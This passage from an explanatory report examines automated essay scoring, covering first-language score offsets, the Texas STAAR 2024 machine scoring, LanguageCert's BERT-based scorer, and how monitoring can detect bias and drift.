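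Gayed ruled out differences in the number of training essays from each group as a cause of the offsets. Korean and Spanish speakers had written nearly the same number (56 and 52), but their offsets were in opposite directions. Chinese speakers had written the most, and their offset was negative.

That leaves two explanations. The model's scores may depend on features linked to a writer's first language, such as typical errors or ways of organising an essay, that the rubric does not reward or penalise. Or the offsets may reflect real differences in quality within each band. For example, the medium band covers ETS scores from 2.5 to 3.5, and German speakers in it may mostly have written essays near the top of that range. The public dataset contains only the bands, so Gayed could not tell these explanations apart.

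The offsets in the table correlate at 0.94 with the percentage of each group's essays that ETS rated high, which is a strong hint that real differences between the groups matter. One would expect this if stronger groups wrote better essays within each band, and if rater error had placed some of their essays in too low a band.

But these effects are probably too small to explain the whole gap between groups. In the medium band, the model gave writers from European language backgrounds (German, French, Italian and Spanish) 0.33 points more than East Asian writers. If scores in each group follow a normal distribution, the percentages in each band imply that the ETS scores in the medium band differed by only about 0.10. Allowing for rater error, with a reliability of 0.80, raises the expected gap in true scores to about 0.16, half of the observed gap. Lower reliability would explain more of it,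 but a substantial bias remains possible.

An earlier result suggests a real difference between scorer and raters for German speakers. Liu, Qi and Lu fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and tested it on essays by speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish. On average, it gave all four groups higher scores than the raters did, and the difference was largest for German speakers, with an SMD of 0.29. This comparison of means avoids the problem that affects comparisons at equal human scores, but it can't show whether the model or the raters were right about the German speakers' essays.

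A gap between human and machine scores doesn't by itself show which is wrong. Raters could be scoring a group's writing too low, the machine could be scoring it too high, or both could be wrong. The apparent reversal from e-rater to Gemma also doesn't show that one of them must be biased, because the researchers used different methods. The e-rater results compare overall means, while Gayed's compare essays within a band, and comparing within a band makes lower-scoring groups appear to be treated worse.

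Researchers need other evidence to find out whether the machine or the raters score more accurately. ETS could compare Gemma's scores with the half-point scores that ETS has not published, or have new raters score a sample of the essays. A separate measure of writing would be better, since new raters may share the original raters' prejudices. If German speakers deserve the higher scores the machine gives them, they should write better in their later coursework than others with the same human score.

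### Texas: one scorer and three million essays

In April 2024 Texas used automated scoring on a far larger scale, in the reading and writing tests of its school assessment programme, STAAR, for grades 3 to 10. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.7 million answers, including 3.2 million essays. Cambium Assessment, which runs the scoring program, did the analysis, so the evidence comes from the state and its contractor, not an outside evaluator.

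Two raters normally score each essay, giving 0 to 3 points for ideas and 0 to 2 for conventions, such as grammar and spelling. The state adds their scores, so a student can earn up to 6 points for ideas and 4 for conventions. If the ideas score is 0, the conventions score must be 0 too.

For each of these qualities, Cambium trained one model to predict the first rater's score and another to predict the second's. The program combines their predictions and reports the most likely total. The company first trained the essay models on a 2022 field test. To reflect how students wrote and raters scored in 2024, it then retrained them on human-scored essays from that year's test and rescored every answer.

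The program also decides which essays people read:

| What happened to the essay | Share of essays |
|---|---|
| A fixed rule gave it 0 and nobody read it | 10.0% |
| People scored it as part of a random check | 9.0% |
| Experts scored it because the program flagged something unusual | 3.7% |
| People scored it because the program had low confidence | 16.5% |
| The program's score stood | about 61% |

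The fixed rules apply to essays that are blank, under nine words long, mainly in Spanish, or mostly repeated or copied text, and to refusals such as "I don't know". A person's score always replaces the program's. People scored 29% of the essays overall, from 24% in grade 10 to 38% in grade 5.

The state required total scores to have a QWK of at least 0.70 and an SMD between -0.15 and 0.15. All eight essay tasks met these requirements in the random sample, with QWKs of 0.86 to 0.92 for ideas and 0.81 to 0.88 for conventions. These values measure agreement between total scores, so they are not comparable with agreement between two single raters. The agency also reports a fairer comparison, between each model and the one rater it was trained to imitate. For ideas, agreement was 0.76 to 0.87 between the models and their raters, and 0.73 to 0.84 between the raters. By this measure, the program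 agreed with a rater at least as well as another rater did.

The random sample was not entirely independent, because Cambium had used an average of 17% of the essays in it to retrain and check the models. This probably made little difference, since in grade 10, where the share was only 6%, QWK was still 0.87 for ideas and 0.82 for conventions.

A good SMD can also hide differences at the bottom of the scale. In grade 5, raters gave 47% of the sampled essays a 0 for ideas and the program gave 38%, although the average scores were almost equal (1.73 and 1.75). The program gave fewer zeros for ideas than the raters did in all eight grades. These figures don't show whether the fixed rules gave zeros correctly, because the agency left those essays out of the agreement figures. The agency chose the rules using 2023 data, but the 2024 results don't include a human check of the 10% of essays the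 rules applied to.

Sending low-confidence essays to people was clearly worthwhile. On these essays, the program's QWK with raters fell to between 0.51 and 0.76 for ideas and between 0.38 and 0.67 for conventions. Raters also agreed with each other much less than usual, partly because the scores varied less. Human scores for these essays are therefore not necessarily accurate, but the program did identify many essays that it scored badly. The essays that kept the program's score were probably easier to score than the random sample, so its agreement with raters on them should be somewhat higher than the published figures.

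The agency compared results for girls and boys, Black, Latino and White students, economically disadvantaged students, and "emergent bilingual" students, who are still learning English. Average QWK ranged only from 0.87 to 0.89 for ideas and from 0.82 to 0.84 for conventions. The average SMD was never larger than 0.04.

Averaging over eight grades hides some larger differences. For conventions in grade 3, the program scored White students 0.15 of a standard deviation lower than raters did, which was at the limit, and emergent bilingual students 0.08 lower. In grade 7 it scored emergent bilingual students 0.10 higher. A limit of 0.10 for individual groups would have flagged the grade 3 result for White students. But the differences do not consistently favour or disadvantage one group, so a general bias against emergent bilingual students is unlikely.

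The group results also omit essays that the fixed rules scored 0, and English learners may have written more than their share of these. In grades 6 to 10, emergent bilingual students wrote 21–25% of the sampled essays but 23–27% of the sampled short answers. A likely reason is that the rules removed more of their essays, since students with little English are more likely to write short, copied or Spanish text. The agency could check this by reporting how many essays from each group the rules scored 0 and having people read a sample of them.

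### LanguageCert's evidence about its own scorer

LanguageCert, a provider of English examinations, has published an early study of the automated scorer for its academic writing test, which universities use to judge whether applicants know enough English to study there. The study, *Operational Validation Evidence for the LANGUAGECERT Automated Writing Scoring System* (Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis, 2025), compared machine and human scores for 2,394 candidates. Each candidate described a chart or table and wrote an argumentative essay, each marked out of 32. The scorer combines a fine-tuned BERT model with counts of features such as sentence length and vocabulary.

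The rank correlation between machine and human totals was 0.87 on both tasks. The correlation was lowest for organisation and coherence, at about 0.75. The machine's scores were slightly lower on average than the human scores (SMD about −0.07) and had only 86% of their spread. Human examiners gave some candidates the full 32 points, but the machine's highest score was 28.

About 1.5% of the machine's scores differed enough from the human score to require review by a chief examiner, compared with about 10% when two people mark a script. This doesn't show that the machine is more reliable than a person, because its scores were compared with final human scores, which chief examiners had already corrected where necessary. The 10% comes from comparing two raters before any correction. Coniam and colleagues acknowledge this and plan a second study with several independent raters per script, which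 would allow a fair comparison.

The researchers also do not state whether the 2,232 scripts used to train the scorer were among those they analysed. If many were, the agreement figures would be too high. A third study will look at differences between groups of candidates. The researchers present this first study as a foundation for the other two, and it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence that the scorer is fair.

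### What only monitoring can reveal

A benchmark uses a fixed set of essays, so it can't show what happens when prompts, students or raters change. ETS simulated one such change in its research on the revised GRE. In one phase, described in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (2014), Breyer, Attali and colleagues introduced a bias to mimic training e-rater on a weaker group of candidates than later ones.

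A programme that has people score a random sample of essays can detect such a change as it happens. In Texas, Cambium reviewed agreement on the random sample every day during the test. A sample drawn only from essays with low-confidence scores would not serve this purpose, because an automated scorer can give a new kind of essay the wrong score with high confidence.

Even from a random sample, a programme can't tell whether the raters or the students have changed. If raters become stricter one year, the scores from a scorer trained in earlier years will look too high. If the programme then retrains the scorer on the new ratings, as Texas does, its scores will fall too. Agreement with the raters will stay high, even though students are getting lower scores for the same quality of writing.

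Having this year's raters rescore a set of old essays would show whether their standards have changed. If they give lower scores than the essays first received, they have become stricter. If the scores are unchanged but the gap between human and machine scores has widened on new essays, the writing or the prompts have probably changed.

Changes in how students write are now a particular concern. E-rater overrated essays written entirely by AI, and ETS's *AI-Assisted Writing* warns that the same may happen with essays that students write with heavy help from AI. The mix of groups affected may also change if some students use AI more than others.

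Differences between groups are hard to monitor in a small examination. If human and machine scores correlate at 0.80 and are equally spread out, the standardised mean difference (SMD) between them, estimated from 50 essays, has a margin of error of about 0.18, which is larger than the usual limit of 0.15 on the SMD itself. With 1,000 essays the margin is about 0.04. Texas had several thousand sampled essays even for its smallest reported group in each grade, but an examination with candidates from 200 language backgrounds would need to combine several years of data to estimate the SMD precisely for most of them.

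For students, the most important figure is how many results would change, and neither Texas nor LanguageCert has published it in these studies. A modest bias can have a large effect near a pass mark. Suppose a group's scores are normally distributed with a mean at the pass mark, so that half the group should pass. If the machine scores the group 0.3 of a standard deviation too low, 38% will pass. If the machine score is averaged with an unbiased human score, and the spread stays the same, 44% will pass.

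Requests for rescoring can reveal individual mistakes but are a poor guide to how common mistakes are. Schools and candidates mostly challenge scores that seem too low, so a large share of the challenged scores may rise even if the scorer is accurate on average. Scores that are too high are rarely found this way. To estimate both kinds of error, a programme would need people to rescore a random sample of essays from candidates on both sides of the pass mark, without seeing the original scores.
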